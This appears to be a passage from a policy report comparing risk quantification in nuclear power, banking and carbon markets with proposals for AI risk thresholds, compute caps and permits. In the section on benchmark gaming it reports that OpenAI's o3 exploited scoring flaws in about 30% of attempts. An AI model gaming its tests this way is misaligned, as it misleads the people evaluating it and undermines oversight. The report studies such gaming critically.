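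Countries agree much less about these curves than about individual risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, under which an accident that kills 1,000 people is unacceptable if it's expected once in 10,000 years and acceptable if it's expected once in a million. Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels are 100,000 times stricter. Engineers in both countries can calculate the frequency of an accident in the same way, but the calculation doesn't determine how much risk to allow.

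Regulators can merge their limits for harms that are alike. American regulators once set separate risk limits for flying debris, toxic gas and blast from rocket launches, at 30 in a million each. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined.

### Banking

A bank's capital is the money from its owners that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under an international agreement reached in Basel in 1988, a bank needs capital worth at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets:

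Risk-weighted assets = Σ (amount lent × risk weight)

The original weights were 0% for the government bonds of rich countries, 50% for home mortgages and 100% for loans to companies. A bank with $100 million of each had $150 million of risk-weighted assets and needed $12 million of capital.

These weights were crude, and a revised agreement in 2004 let large banks calculate their own, using models that estimate how likely each borrower is to default and how much of the loan the bank would then lose. This should have been more accurate, but every lower estimate also saved the bank money. If a model cuts the weight on $100 million of mortgages from 50% to 10%, the bank needs $0.8 million of capital for them instead of $4 million.

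At large Swedish banks, the models gave mortgages an average risk weight of about 5%. Swedish households had rarely defaulted, so the banks had evidence for a low weight, but their records came mostly from good years. The Swedish regulator imposed a minimum of 15% in 2013 and raised it to 25% the next year. Also in 2013, the committee that writes the Basel rules compared banks' models and found that banks with identical loans could report capital ratios up to two percentage points above or below a benchmark of 10%. Once a 2017 agreement fully applies, a bank can't use its own models to bring its risk-weighted total below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give.

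Standard risk weights can be wrong too. European banks could give Greek government bonds a risk weight of zero, but private investors lost more than half of the bonds' face value when Greece restructured its debt in 2012.

### What the industries have in common

These calculations work best when the system has clear limits, engineers know how it can fail, and records show how often it does.

| Field | What the calculation covers | Evidence | Main harm |
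|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | One plant | Tests and breakdowns of parts | Release of radiation |
| Radiation safety | The human body | Cancer among people with known doses | Cancer |
| Aviation | One type of aircraft | Flight hours and failures of parts | Deaths in crashes |
| Major hazards | One site or transport route | Leaks, fires and explosions elsewhere | Deaths nearby |
| Banking | One bank's loans | Past defaults | Lost money |
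| General-purpose AI | Almost any use of a model | Few comparable failures | Many kinds |

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast, following a workshop with 22 experts. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually specify in advance how a system might fail. But a general-purpose AI model works in open-ended settings, its reasoning is hard to inspect, and its errors may look like correct answers.

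Banking fits the pattern least well of the five older fields, because borrowers and banks change their behaviour and many loans can go bad at once. It is also the only one where companies routinely exchange one risk for another. With a mortgage risk weight of 10%, a bank can replace $100 million of company loans with $1 billion of mortgages and need no more capital. A nuclear plant isn't allowed to exceed its safety limits just because another plant is unusually safe. Core damage frequencies can be added up, but a damaged core is worse near a city than in a desert. Most of these units are therefore used to check risk against a limit. Banking's risk weights work most like a currency, and they have also given companies the strongest reason to distort the measurement.

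### Risk thresholds for AI

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that AI companies and regulators should also state how much risk is too much. A company might promise, for example, that releasing a model will not raise the yearly chance of a certain kind of cyberattack by more than a stated number of percentage points. Companies could then compare the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in a single unit, either expected deaths or dollars, and spend their safety budgets where they would prevent the most harm.

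They did not think anyone could estimate these risks reliably enough in 2024 to base decisions directly on the estimates. They recommended relying mainly on capability thresholds and using risk thresholds to help set them. They also foresaw that AI companies, like banks, would have a reason to produce low estimates if they had to stay below a limit. One of their remedies is to split a risk into steps and have different people estimate each one, so that someone who sees only the chance of obtaining a virus, for example, can't easily adjust the final answer.

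This would require a fault tree for AI, like those used in nuclear power. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes a method for tracing the paths from a model's abilities to harm in society. Jackson and colleagues explain that the method produces broad bands of risk instead of exact probabilities, because nobody has failure records for AI like those for pumps.

### Cyberattacks in four factors

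Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did attempt exact figures. They built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and used the same formula for each:

Expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of the steps, as in a fault tree. Small improvements at each step can therefore greatly increase the overall chance. If an attack has five steps and each works half the time, the attack succeeds 3% of the time. If AI raises each step's chance to 70%, the attack succeeds 17% of the time.

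Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts how much each factor would change if an AI model could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. They approached 43 experts, and nine took part. These nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, because it alone required 50 estimates from each person. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts.

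In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of late 2025 increased the expected damage. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. In the scenario both groups covered, their estimates of the total increase could differ by more than a factor of ten. AI seemed to reduce the damage in two scenarios, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

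Because the factors are multiplied together, their errors multiply too. If each of the four could be three times too high, the total could be 81 times too high. Errors in different factors sometimes cancel, but one mistaken belief about AI could make all four too high or all four too low. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models assume the factors are independent, which is rarely justified. Checking this assumption gets harder as models add factors, since five factors have ten pairs that might be related and ten factors have 45. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, diagrams that let the probability of one event depend on others, but someone still has to supply the probabilities.

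Even the damage from ordinary cybercrime is uncertain. Lukosiute (2026) wrote *Global Cybercrime Damages* to narrow earlier estimates that differed by several powers of ten. If researchers don't know how much damage criminals do without AI, they can't convert a percentage increase from AI into dollars.

### From a laboratory result to expected deaths

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) comes closest to giving a conversion factor from a measured ability to harm. Righetti imagines a trial in which AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and a second test in which it helps people draw up workable plans for an attack. Righetti then estimates how many people could make such a virus, how many would try, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people would die. Six experts and five skilled forecasters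 reviewed the work and gave their own figures.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters about a broader risk, any human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The table shows the central yearly estimates, including the median expert's answer from that survey.

| Estimate | Without the AI abilities | With them | 90% range with them |
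|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti: chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker | 0.15% | 1.0% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Righetti: expected deaths | 2,000 | 14,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 |
| Righetti's reviewers: expected deaths | 2,000 | 8,000 | 550 to 250,000 |
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*: chance of a human-caused epidemic | 0.3% | 1.5% | not given here |

Righetti's central estimate is that these abilities would cause 12,000 extra deaths a year, a loss Righetti values at about $100 billion. The top of the range for expected deaths is about 250 times the bottom. Official estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide vary at least as widely, but a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it. Righetti's figures also assume no safeguards, so they would not apply to a model with effective ones.

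The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports how forecasters responded to the 2025 laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no significant advantage. Most slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their answers moved closer together. They also predicted that an outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. This gives a conversion rate between trial results and outbreak risk, but it rests on the forecasters' judgement, which could be wrong even where they agree.

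Estimates for cyberattacks can draw on only a little history. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) studies programs that spread from computer to computer and destroy data. It estimates that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the most powerful kind of attack code, expected damage would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The top of each 90% range is between 10 and 100 times the bottom.

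The historical rate of cyberattacks that do at least $1 billion of damage, about 13% a year, is based on only two attacks since 2009. Both happened in 2017, within two months of a leak of attack code from the US National Security Agency, and both used that code, so they are weaker evidence than two unrelated attacks would be. There is no historical record for larger disasters. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* calculates that $100 billion of damage would require a blackout of about a week for 100 million people, roughly 10,000 times as much disruption as any cyberattack on a grid has caused.

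### Asking insurers to price a disaster

In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (August 2026), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, proposed a way to get numbers for disasters that haven't happened. They want to copy a programme the United States set up after the 11 September 2001 attacks, under which the government shares the largest losses from terrorism with insurers.

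Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack. In the 2026 version, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia, while others attack a large cloud provider with malicious software. The Treasury specifies where the plane hits and how long the cloud service takes to recover. Every insurer above a certain size must then estimate what it would owe on its own policies, and how much of the loss other insurers and the government would cover. A contractor combines the estimates and removes the companies' names. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, the total was more than $240 billion.

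Carpenter and colleagues propose that insurers do the same for AI disasters. The existing programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year, and more than 90% of the relevant insurers respond. They argue that even though an AI disaster could be global and set off others, much of the damage would resemble that from events insurers already study, such as epidemics and computer network failures. They add that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in autumn 2001.

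The proposal would supply only half of a risk estimate, because insurers would assume that the disaster happens and not estimate its probability. They would also count only the losses they insure, which excludes much of the harm from, say, a stolen election.

But if every insurer prices the same fault in the exercise, the government could see the total losses, which companies working alone would miss. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that many businesses depend on a few AI developers, so one fault could cause losses for all of them at once. Insurers also lack figures on how often losses occur, which CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* would address with a federal database of AI incidents.

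### Adversaries and moving targets

A serious objection to all these estimates is that attackers adapt, and the nuclear industry's own practice supports it. When the United States adopted its nuclear safety goals in 1986, it left out sabotage. Plants must instead be able to defend themselves against an attacking force that the regulator specifies. Unlike a mechanical fault, a saboteur looks for a plant's weakest point, and if guards block one entrance he may try another. The chance of an attack therefore depends on the defences, and past attacks are a poor guide to the next one. Righetti acknowledges that experts on nuclear terrorism have used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions.

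AI systems also change faster than researchers can assess them. Before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, Halstead and Righetti asked experts and forecasters when AI would give hackers the ability described in their worm scenario. The median answer was 2031 among experts and 2029 among forecasters. After Mythos appeared in 2026, Halstead and Righetti called both dates conservative, though they had not established that Mythos met their definition of that ability.

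Defenders of the estimates can reply that nuclear risk assessment had problems at first too. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large study to use fault trees and event trees on reactors, estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. An official review in 1978 concluded that the study had greatly understated its own uncertainty, and in January 1979 the regulator withdrew its support for the study's summary. Two months later a core partly melted at Three Mile Island. The accident began with a small loss of cooling water that operators made worse. The study had drawn attention to both small leaks and human error, so its list of what could go wrong was useful even though its headline number was unreliable.

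Murray and colleagues hope that AI will make the same move from descriptions to numbers, and argue that publishing figures lets experts see exactly where they disagree. Nuclear power is a fair guide to how large early errors can be, but its errors were easier to reduce. Reactors run for decades with similar pumps and valves, so each year's records improve the next estimate, whereas AI developers replace their leading models within months.

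In Righetti's calculation, AI changes only two of the six factors: how many people could make a virus and how many would try. The other four are the number of people in each group, the chance that somebody stops them, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths. Better evidence on those four would still be useful when the next AI model is released, and a new laboratory trial could update the estimate of how many people could make the virus.

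## How has carbon accounting been gamed, and what does that warn of for AI?

Banks that could lower their own risk weights did so, and carbon credits gave factories and forest owners a similar reason to adjust their numbers. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it is used as a target. Charles Goodhart was writing about British monetary policy, where a statistical link between the money supply and the wider economy weakened once officials tried to base decisions on it.

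Carbon accounting has been gamed in four ways. Factories made more of a gas to earn money by destroying it. Project developers claimed credit against invented baselines. Companies and countries moved emissions outside what was counted, and governments set caps higher than actual emissions. The unit was sound, since a tonne of carbon dioxide caused the same warming throughout, but that did not prevent any of these failures.

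### Making a gas to be paid for destroying it

The Kyoto Protocol set no emission limits for developing countries, but projects there could earn credits under its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). Each credit represented one tonne of CO2e prevented, and a rich country that bought it could emit one extra tonne. Some of the most profitable projects destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. HFC-23 had an official GWP of 11,700, so each tonne destroyed earned 11,700 credits.

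Schneider, Graichen and Stricker (2004), in *Submission to the CDM Executive Board on HFC-23 CDM projects*, calculated what this would do to a factory's accounts:

1. Making a kilogram of refrigerant also produces 0.04 kilograms of HFC-23, at the rate the rules then assumed.
2. That waste counts as 0.04 × 11,700, or 468 kilograms of CO2e, which earns 0.468 of a credit.
3. If a credit sells for $10 and destroying the gas costs $0.30 per tonne of CO2e, the factory gains 0.468 × $9.70, or $4.54.
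4. The refrigerant itself costs about $1.70 to make.

The factory could give the refrigerant away and still make $2.84 on every kilogram. Once credits cost more than about $4, somebody could profitably build a factory just to destroy its waste.

The CDM later added limits meant to prevent this. Only existing factories could take part, and they earned credits only on output up to their highest recent level. The rules also capped the waste rate that counted at 3% or the factory's lowest recent rate, whichever was lower. Even so, HFC-23 projects had earned 52% of all CDM credits by mid-2010, according to the CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001*.

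Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) examined records from 19 of these projects. Waste rates varied widely before the scheme, but under it most factories stayed at or just above the highest rate that earned credits. Two factories used up a year's allowance early, and both produced less waste while they could earn no credits. One of them, in China, averaged a waste rate of 1.1% over five months, compared with 1.64% in its lowest year before the scheme. The panel also found that twelve factories stopped making refrigerant when they reached their production limit. One of the factories in Carbon Market Watch's data restarted on the first day of the next crediting year.

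Two factories are a small sample, and the panel pointed out that waste rates also depend on factors such as the catalyst's age. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, concluded only that the claimed cuts "may partly not be real". The evidence from Russia is stronger. Factories there sold credits under a related scheme, Joint Implementation, which let the host country approve its own projects. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* describes a factory in Perm whose waste of another gas, sulphur hexafluoride, rose from 2% of useful output to 16.9% once it could earn credits. Schneider estimates that Russian factories received 28 to 33 million extra credits.

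In June 2011, *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) banned companies from using HFC-23 credits in the EU's carbon market from 2013. The European Commission argued that the high returns encouraged factories to make as much HCFC-22 as the rules allowed, while European governments were paying to phase out the same chemical. That November, the CDM's board cut the credits for these projects by two-thirds, according to *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue* (2011) by the campaign group EIA. Both decisions came seven years after Schneider and colleagues published their calculations.

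### Baselines that nobody can observe

A credit stands for emissions that didn't happen, so somebody has to estimate what would have happened without the project:

Credits = baseline emissions − actual emissions − leakage

Inspectors can measure a project's actual emissions but not its baseline, which is what would have been emitted without the project. Suppose a project emits 60,000 tonnes and has no leakage, meaning it pushes no emissions elsewhere. With a baseline of 100,000 tonnes, it earns 40,000 credits. If emissions without the project would really have been 65,000 tonnes, only 5,000 of those credits are genuine, so a baseline that is 54% too high has produced eight times as many credits as it should have.

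Michael Wara, who studies environmental law at Stanford, explains that the Clean Development Mechanism needed baselines because the countries selling credits had no cap. He found that developers and regulators tried to make baselines as high as possible. A government that might have banned a pollutant, for example, had a reason to wait and let foreigners pay for its removal.

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, which had received about a fifth of all credits ever issued.

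| Type of project | Share of credits that were real reductions |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23 | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying sulphur hexafluoride | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | No significant reduction found |
| Forest management in the United States | No significant reduction found |

Overall, less than 16% of the credits were real. Of 972 million credits, 812 million probably were not.

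HFC-23 projects caused the biggest scandal but did best in this comparison. A factory has little reason to destroy the gas without credits, so the emissions cut was mostly genuine, even though gaming inflated it. A wind farm, by contrast, earns most of its money from electricity. The Chinese wind farms that received credits were apparently no less viable than those built without them, so many of them would have been built anyway.

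A baseline can be wrong even if nobody lies. In the American forest scheme, the baseline was often the average amount of carbon in similar forests nearby. The scheme attracted owners who had cut fewer trees than average for decades, because they could earn credits without changing anything.

These estimates are uncertain too, because researchers also have to estimate what would have happened without the projects. Two teams that studied the same 26 forest projects estimated that 10.5% and 18.5% of the credits were genuine. Newer studies give similar figures. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, a 2025 study of 52 projects, puts the share at 13.2%. The University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* reports that 44 projects issued almost eleven times as many credits as they should have, which would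 make about 9% genuine, although four in five of those projects did protect forest.

The Cambridge researchers want to keep forest credits but issue far fewer of them at a higher price, and they trace much of the excess to nine large projects. Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi (2025) find in *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* that the most widely used programmes often overstate their effect by a factor of five to ten or more, despite repeated reforms. Lezak blames "systematic, deep-seated problems" rather than a few bad cases, according to the Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment. The nine projects may explain much of the excess in forest credits, but not why credits for stoves, wind farms and waste gases are also overstated.

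One likely reason is that buyers seldom complain, because a company that buys a worthless credit can still use it to claim a lower carbon footprint. 10 New Insights in Climate Science's *Carbon credit markets* cites a study finding that most of the 20 largest corporate buyers consistently relied on cheap, low-quality credits.

### Moving emissions outside the count

Makers of adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon, can earn credits by destroying the nitrous oxide they produce. The European Commission found that these credits gave foreign factories such an advantage that production was moving to them from the EU. Europe's reported emissions fall when a factory there closes, even if a factory in another country makes the same product and releases just as much gas.

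The same thing happens on a larger scale through ordinary trade. Under United Nations rules, countries report the emissions produced within their borders, not those from making the goods they import. Glen Peters and colleagues estimated in 2011 that net emissions transferred this way from rich countries to developing ones had grown from 0.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990 to 1.6 billion in 2008, an increase larger than the cuts rich countries had made under Kyoto. This made rich countries' totals look better, though most of it wasn't gaming, since companies had many other reasons to manufacture in China.

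Companies can also lower their reported emissions by buying renewable energy certificates. A wind farm receives one certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates and can sell it separately from the electricity. Suppose a company uses 100,000 megawatt-hours from a grid that emits half a tonne per megawatt-hour, causing 50,000 tonnes of emissions. If it buys 100,000 certificates from an old wind farm, it can report zero emissions from its electricity, though the same power stations are still running. In 2022, Anders Bjørn and colleagues studied 115 companies with climate targets. They estimated that if the companies kept using certificates at the same rate, 42% of their promised cuts in electricity emissions would not be real.

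### A cap above actual emissions

When the EU's carbon market opened in 2005, governments had no verified record of what each factory emitted, so they relied heavily on forecasts from industry, which had a reason to guess high because the permits were mostly free. The first verified figures, published in spring 2006, showed that companies had received about 4% more permits than they needed. The permit price fell from about €30 to less than half that within weeks. It was close to zero by the end of 2007, because companies couldn't save these permits for later years.

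The second round began in 2008 with a tighter cap, but a recession then cut industrial output. Companies also used more than a billion credits from abroad, including many for destroying HFC-23. By 2013 they held about 2 billion spare permits, more than a year's worth of emissions. BBC News' *Carbon credits undercut climate change actions* (2015) reports an estimate that doubtful Joint Implementation credits alone may have undermined the EU's targets by 400 million tonnes.

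The EU delayed the sale of 900 million permits, and in 2019 it opened a reserve that automatically removes permits from the market when too many are unused. It also made the cap fall faster, by 4.3% a year from 2024, compared with 1.74% earlier. The price briefly passed €100 in 2023. These changes took more than a decade, even though the EU had reliable annual figures for nearly all of that time.

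### Choosing the best of 27 scores

AI companies don't yet earn credits for reducing risk, so the closest evidence of gaming comes from the tests they use to advertise their models. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model there privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions this way before it released Llama 4.

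Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if every version is equally good. Suppose 27 versions all deserve 1,300 points, but chance moves each measured score by about 10 points. The highest of the 27 will be about 1,320 on average, while a company that tests only one version will average 1,300. In practice some versions are better than others, so only part of the gain from picking the best is luck.

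Singh and colleagues also found that companies could use data from the site to train their models for it. In one experiment, adding such data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. The site's operators disputed some of the figures and said any developer could test models before release. They did not deny that private testing took place.

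A company can also test one model and release another, as Meta did with Llama 4. The version that came second on Chatbot Arena in April 2025 was an experimental one tuned for conversation. When the site tested the version that people could download, it came 32nd.

A score can also be too high because the test questions were in the training data, a problem called contamination. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote new school mathematics problems to match GSM8K, an older public test. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models showed little sign of this. Contamination can therefore distort comparisons between models without explaining most of the progress in AI.

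Models can cheat on tests without any instruction from the company. METR found in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had exploited flaws in the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks. AI regulators therefore have to watch the model as well as the company, whereas carbon regulators only have to watch the people who run the plant.

In all these cases, companies want high scores. On a test for dangerous abilities, a company may prefer a low score, because a high one can delay a release or require expensive safeguards. It could get a low score by testing less thoroughly. Customers may notice if a model performs worse than advertised, but they have much less reason to check whether it is more dangerous than reported.

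### Missing incidents and chips built to a limit

The clearest case of under-reporting comes from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car subsidiary. In October 2023, one of its robotaxis hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to the federal safety regulator. It later admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. Investigators could prove the omission because the robotaxi had recorded video. An equally serious failure inside an AI company may leave evidence only in the company's own logs.

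An incomplete definition can have the same effect as a false report, as happened under California's reporting law in the summer of 2026. Counts of training compute have a similar gap because the rules leave out some kinds of computing.

Chip makers have designed products to fit a numerical limit. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, using limits on processing power and on how fast chips exchange data. NVIDIA soon offered a version of its A100 with the same processing power but slower connections, which put it below the limit. It did this legally and openly. A year later the government changed the limits to cover the new chip and its successor, but Chinese companies had already been able to buy both. Gupta and Reddie observe that Chinese firms trained leading models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the export rules.

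There is much less evidence that developers size their models to stay under a legal threshold. A regulator could look for an unusual number of models just below the threshold, much as Carbon Market Watch noticed how many factories stayed just above the waste rate that earned them the most credits. But the main AI laws require developers to report only when they cross the threshold, so outsiders lack the figures to run this check.

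### When the number drifts honestly

A measure can also become less informative without any gaming. Better algorithms, for example, helped keep most of Anthropic's 2026 models below 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers have good reasons to save compute whether or not a law counts it, but the regulator still has the same problem as if they had cheated, because a capable model falls below the threshold.

Carbon accounting has had this problem too. Refrigerant factories had a reason to cut their HFC-23 waste even without credits, because less HFC-23 means less wasted fluorine. DuPont reached a waste rate of 1.37% at its Louisville factory and said this made economic sense. The rules of the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) assumed that factories would keep their 2000–2004 waste rates, for some projects until 2030, so ordinary technical progress would have earned credits as if the scheme had caused it.

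A regulator can tell gaming from drift by checking whether behaviour changes when the reward does. The two refrigerant factories produced less waste when they couldn't earn credits, which suggests gaming. If AI developers kept improving their algorithms at the same rate after a government repealed its compute threshold, the improvement would be drift. Penalties can discourage gaming, but they would discourage efficiency if applied to drift, so the regulator has to respond to drift by updating the measure.

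### Which remedies carry over

*Audits* would help most with false reports. An auditor could check how many versions of a model a company tested, whether it released the same one, and whether its incident reports match its logs. But the CDM's independent auditors could only confirm that a factory had destroyed its waste gas, not that it would have made as much without the credits. Audits also need to be independent, and only 3% of Joint Implementation credits came from projects with international oversight. They also depend on accurate measurements. *Pacifying uncooperative carbon* (Liu, 2017) found significant uncertainty even at coal power stations, where emissions are relatively easy to measure.

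*Conservative baselines* carry over well to AI testing. Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 saga continues* (2011) describes a proposal to calculate a factory's credits from its average past output instead of its maximum, and to lower the waste rate that counted towards credits from 3% to 1% or 1.4%. A leaderboard could similarly publish the average of a company's private test results, or all of them, instead of only the best. Direct measurement also helps. Among the cookstove methods that Probst and colleagues reviewed, the one that metered fuel use had the lowest risk of issuing too many credits, while surveys were vulnerable to people giving the answers that those running the project wanted. For AI, this favours new, secret test questions and observation of real work over a company's own account of its model.

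*Revised factors* are harder to copy. Scientists can update a GWP by measuring a physical quantity, but the compute that better algorithms save depends on the task. A better factor also doesn't remove a bad incentive. When the IPCC raised the GWP of HFC-23 from 11,700 to 14,800 in 2007, the new value was more accurate but would have made each tonne of the waste gas worth about a quarter more in credits.

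Tighter caps worked in Europe because verified figures showed how many permits were spare. A government that capped training compute today would have to rely largely on companies' own forecasts, as European governments did in 2005. It could partly avoid that mistake by requiring audited reports, including on models below the current thresholds, for a few years before issuing permits.

Regulators can also drop a measure that no longer works. The EU stopped accepting HFC-23 credits, and two of the largest certifiers of voluntary credits excluded wind farms in most countries. A law that relies on an AI test should likewise let officials replace the test quickly once its questions leak or companies begin to train for them.

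In 2004, Schneider and colleagues had suggested a simpler solution, using an international fund to pay for the destruction of HFC-23. Destroying the gas cost less than a dollar per tonne of CO2e, so factories didn't need credits worth ten times as much. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, governments went further and agreed to require factories to destroy the gas as far as practicable. Where an AI danger has a known, affordable fix, a regulator can require it directly, which gives companies no reason to create more of the danger.

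## What happens to targets, budgets and permits without a unit tied to harm?

Carbon markets issued hundreds of millions of doubtful credits even though a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Several proposals would set similar limits for AI based on training compute, shares of a company's chips or test scores, but nobody has measured how much harm a unit of any of these adds.

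### The missing calculation

Scientists work out a carbon budget by dividing the warming that governments will still accept by the warming each tonne causes. The equivalent for AI would be:

Compute budget = acceptable risk ÷ risk per unit of compute

Governments haven't agreed on an acceptable level of AI risk, and nobody knows how much risk each unit of compute adds. Suppose a government limited the chance of catastrophe to 1% a year, and its advisers guessed that each training run of 10²⁶ FLOP adds between 0.001% and 1%. The budget would then allow somewhere between one and a thousand such runs a year. The carbon budget for 1.5°C is uncertain too, but the budget for a 33% chance of limiting warming to that level is only seven times the budget for an 83% chance.

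A regulator that can't do this calculation has to base the number on something else, such as the size of today's models, the delay it hopes to cause or the practices of another industry.

### Permits with a risk multiplier

Christoph proposes tradable permits for high-stakes training runs. The scheme has four steps:

1. A regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes, based on compute and signs of capability.
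2. It caps the total compute for those runs over a period, and developers obtain permits for their share.
3. Independent evaluators assess each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse. Their findings set a multiplier that raises or lowers the number of permits the developer needs.
4. Developers trade permits. Random audits and rising penalties discourage cheating.

Suppose companies A and B each want to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and a permit for 10²⁴ FLOP costs $1 million. The evaluators give A a multiplier of 0.5 and B a multiplier of 2, so A pays $50 million and B pays $200 million. If B could match A's safeguards for $100 million, it would save $150 million in permits, a net gain of $50 million. The scheme's main attraction is that a company would profit from better safeguards before anyone had been hurt.

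The multiplier does the same job as a global warming potential, but Christoph gives no method for calculating it. An evaluator might well find that B's safeguards are weaker than A's, but would find it much harder to show that they make B's compute four times as risky per FLOP, as these multipliers imply. If the true ratio were 40, trading would increase total risk. A could cancel its training run and sell its 50 permits to B, which could then use another 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is a quarter of the compute A gave up, but at 40 times the risk per FLOP it would add ten times the risk that A's cancellation removed.

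Christoph also doesn't explain how to set the cap. European officials could set a loose carbon cap at first and then tighten it towards emissions targets that scientists had linked to warming. A compute regulator could start from current use and tighten its cap every year, but it wouldn't know when to stop.

Christoph compares the scheme to bank capital rules, but some banks produced risk weights that were too low even though regulators had decades of defaults to check them against. With $150 million depending on one evaluation, an AI developer would have a similar reason to train its model to do well on the evaluators' tests.

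### A limit on the largest models

In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of a 2025 essay, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes worldwide limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running one. The aim is to prevent superintelligence, which Aguirre thinks nobody could control. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* describe how governments might introduce the limits:

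1. The United States asks companies to stop any training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP.
2. Companies register all runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Large clusters of chips need regular permission from a remote controller to keep working.
3. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips set up an international agency to check compliance.
4. The agency lowers the training limit to make up for better algorithms, or raises it if developers can guarantee safety.

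If a small model learns from a large one, Aguirre would count the compute that went into both, unlike most existing rules.

The essay calls compute a proxy for capability, "which is then a proxy for risk". Its only justification for a limit of 10²⁷ is that no model had used that much compute at the time, and it says a different number might turn out to be better. If David Sacks is right about the size of today's leading models, some companies have already reached the limit. Neither the choice of limit nor a company reaching it shows whether models of that size are dangerous.

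In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues describe a "Pause Button" that would block training above a compute threshold. They prefer compute to tests of dangerous abilities because such tests can't reveal dangers nobody has thought to look for. They expect better algorithms to make any fixed threshold out of date, so a panel of experts would revise it using broad capability tests. For example, if a new model matched the previous best with a third of the compute, the panel could cut the threshold to a third.

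This is a sensible way to keep a threshold useful, but it means capability scores determine how strict the limit is, and FLOP only makes the limit easier to enforce. Al Ramiah and colleagues have not settled which tests the panel should use, and they would add a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

### How a fixed cap loosens

Suppose a government limits every training run to 10²⁶ FLOP and never changes the limit. The table assumes that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three or six each year. Three is close to several published estimates, and six is Ho and colleagues' central estimate.

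| Years after the cap | What 10²⁶ FLOP is worth in first-year methods, threefold gains | The same, sixfold gains | Cap needed to hold capability steady, threefold gains | The same, sixfold gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

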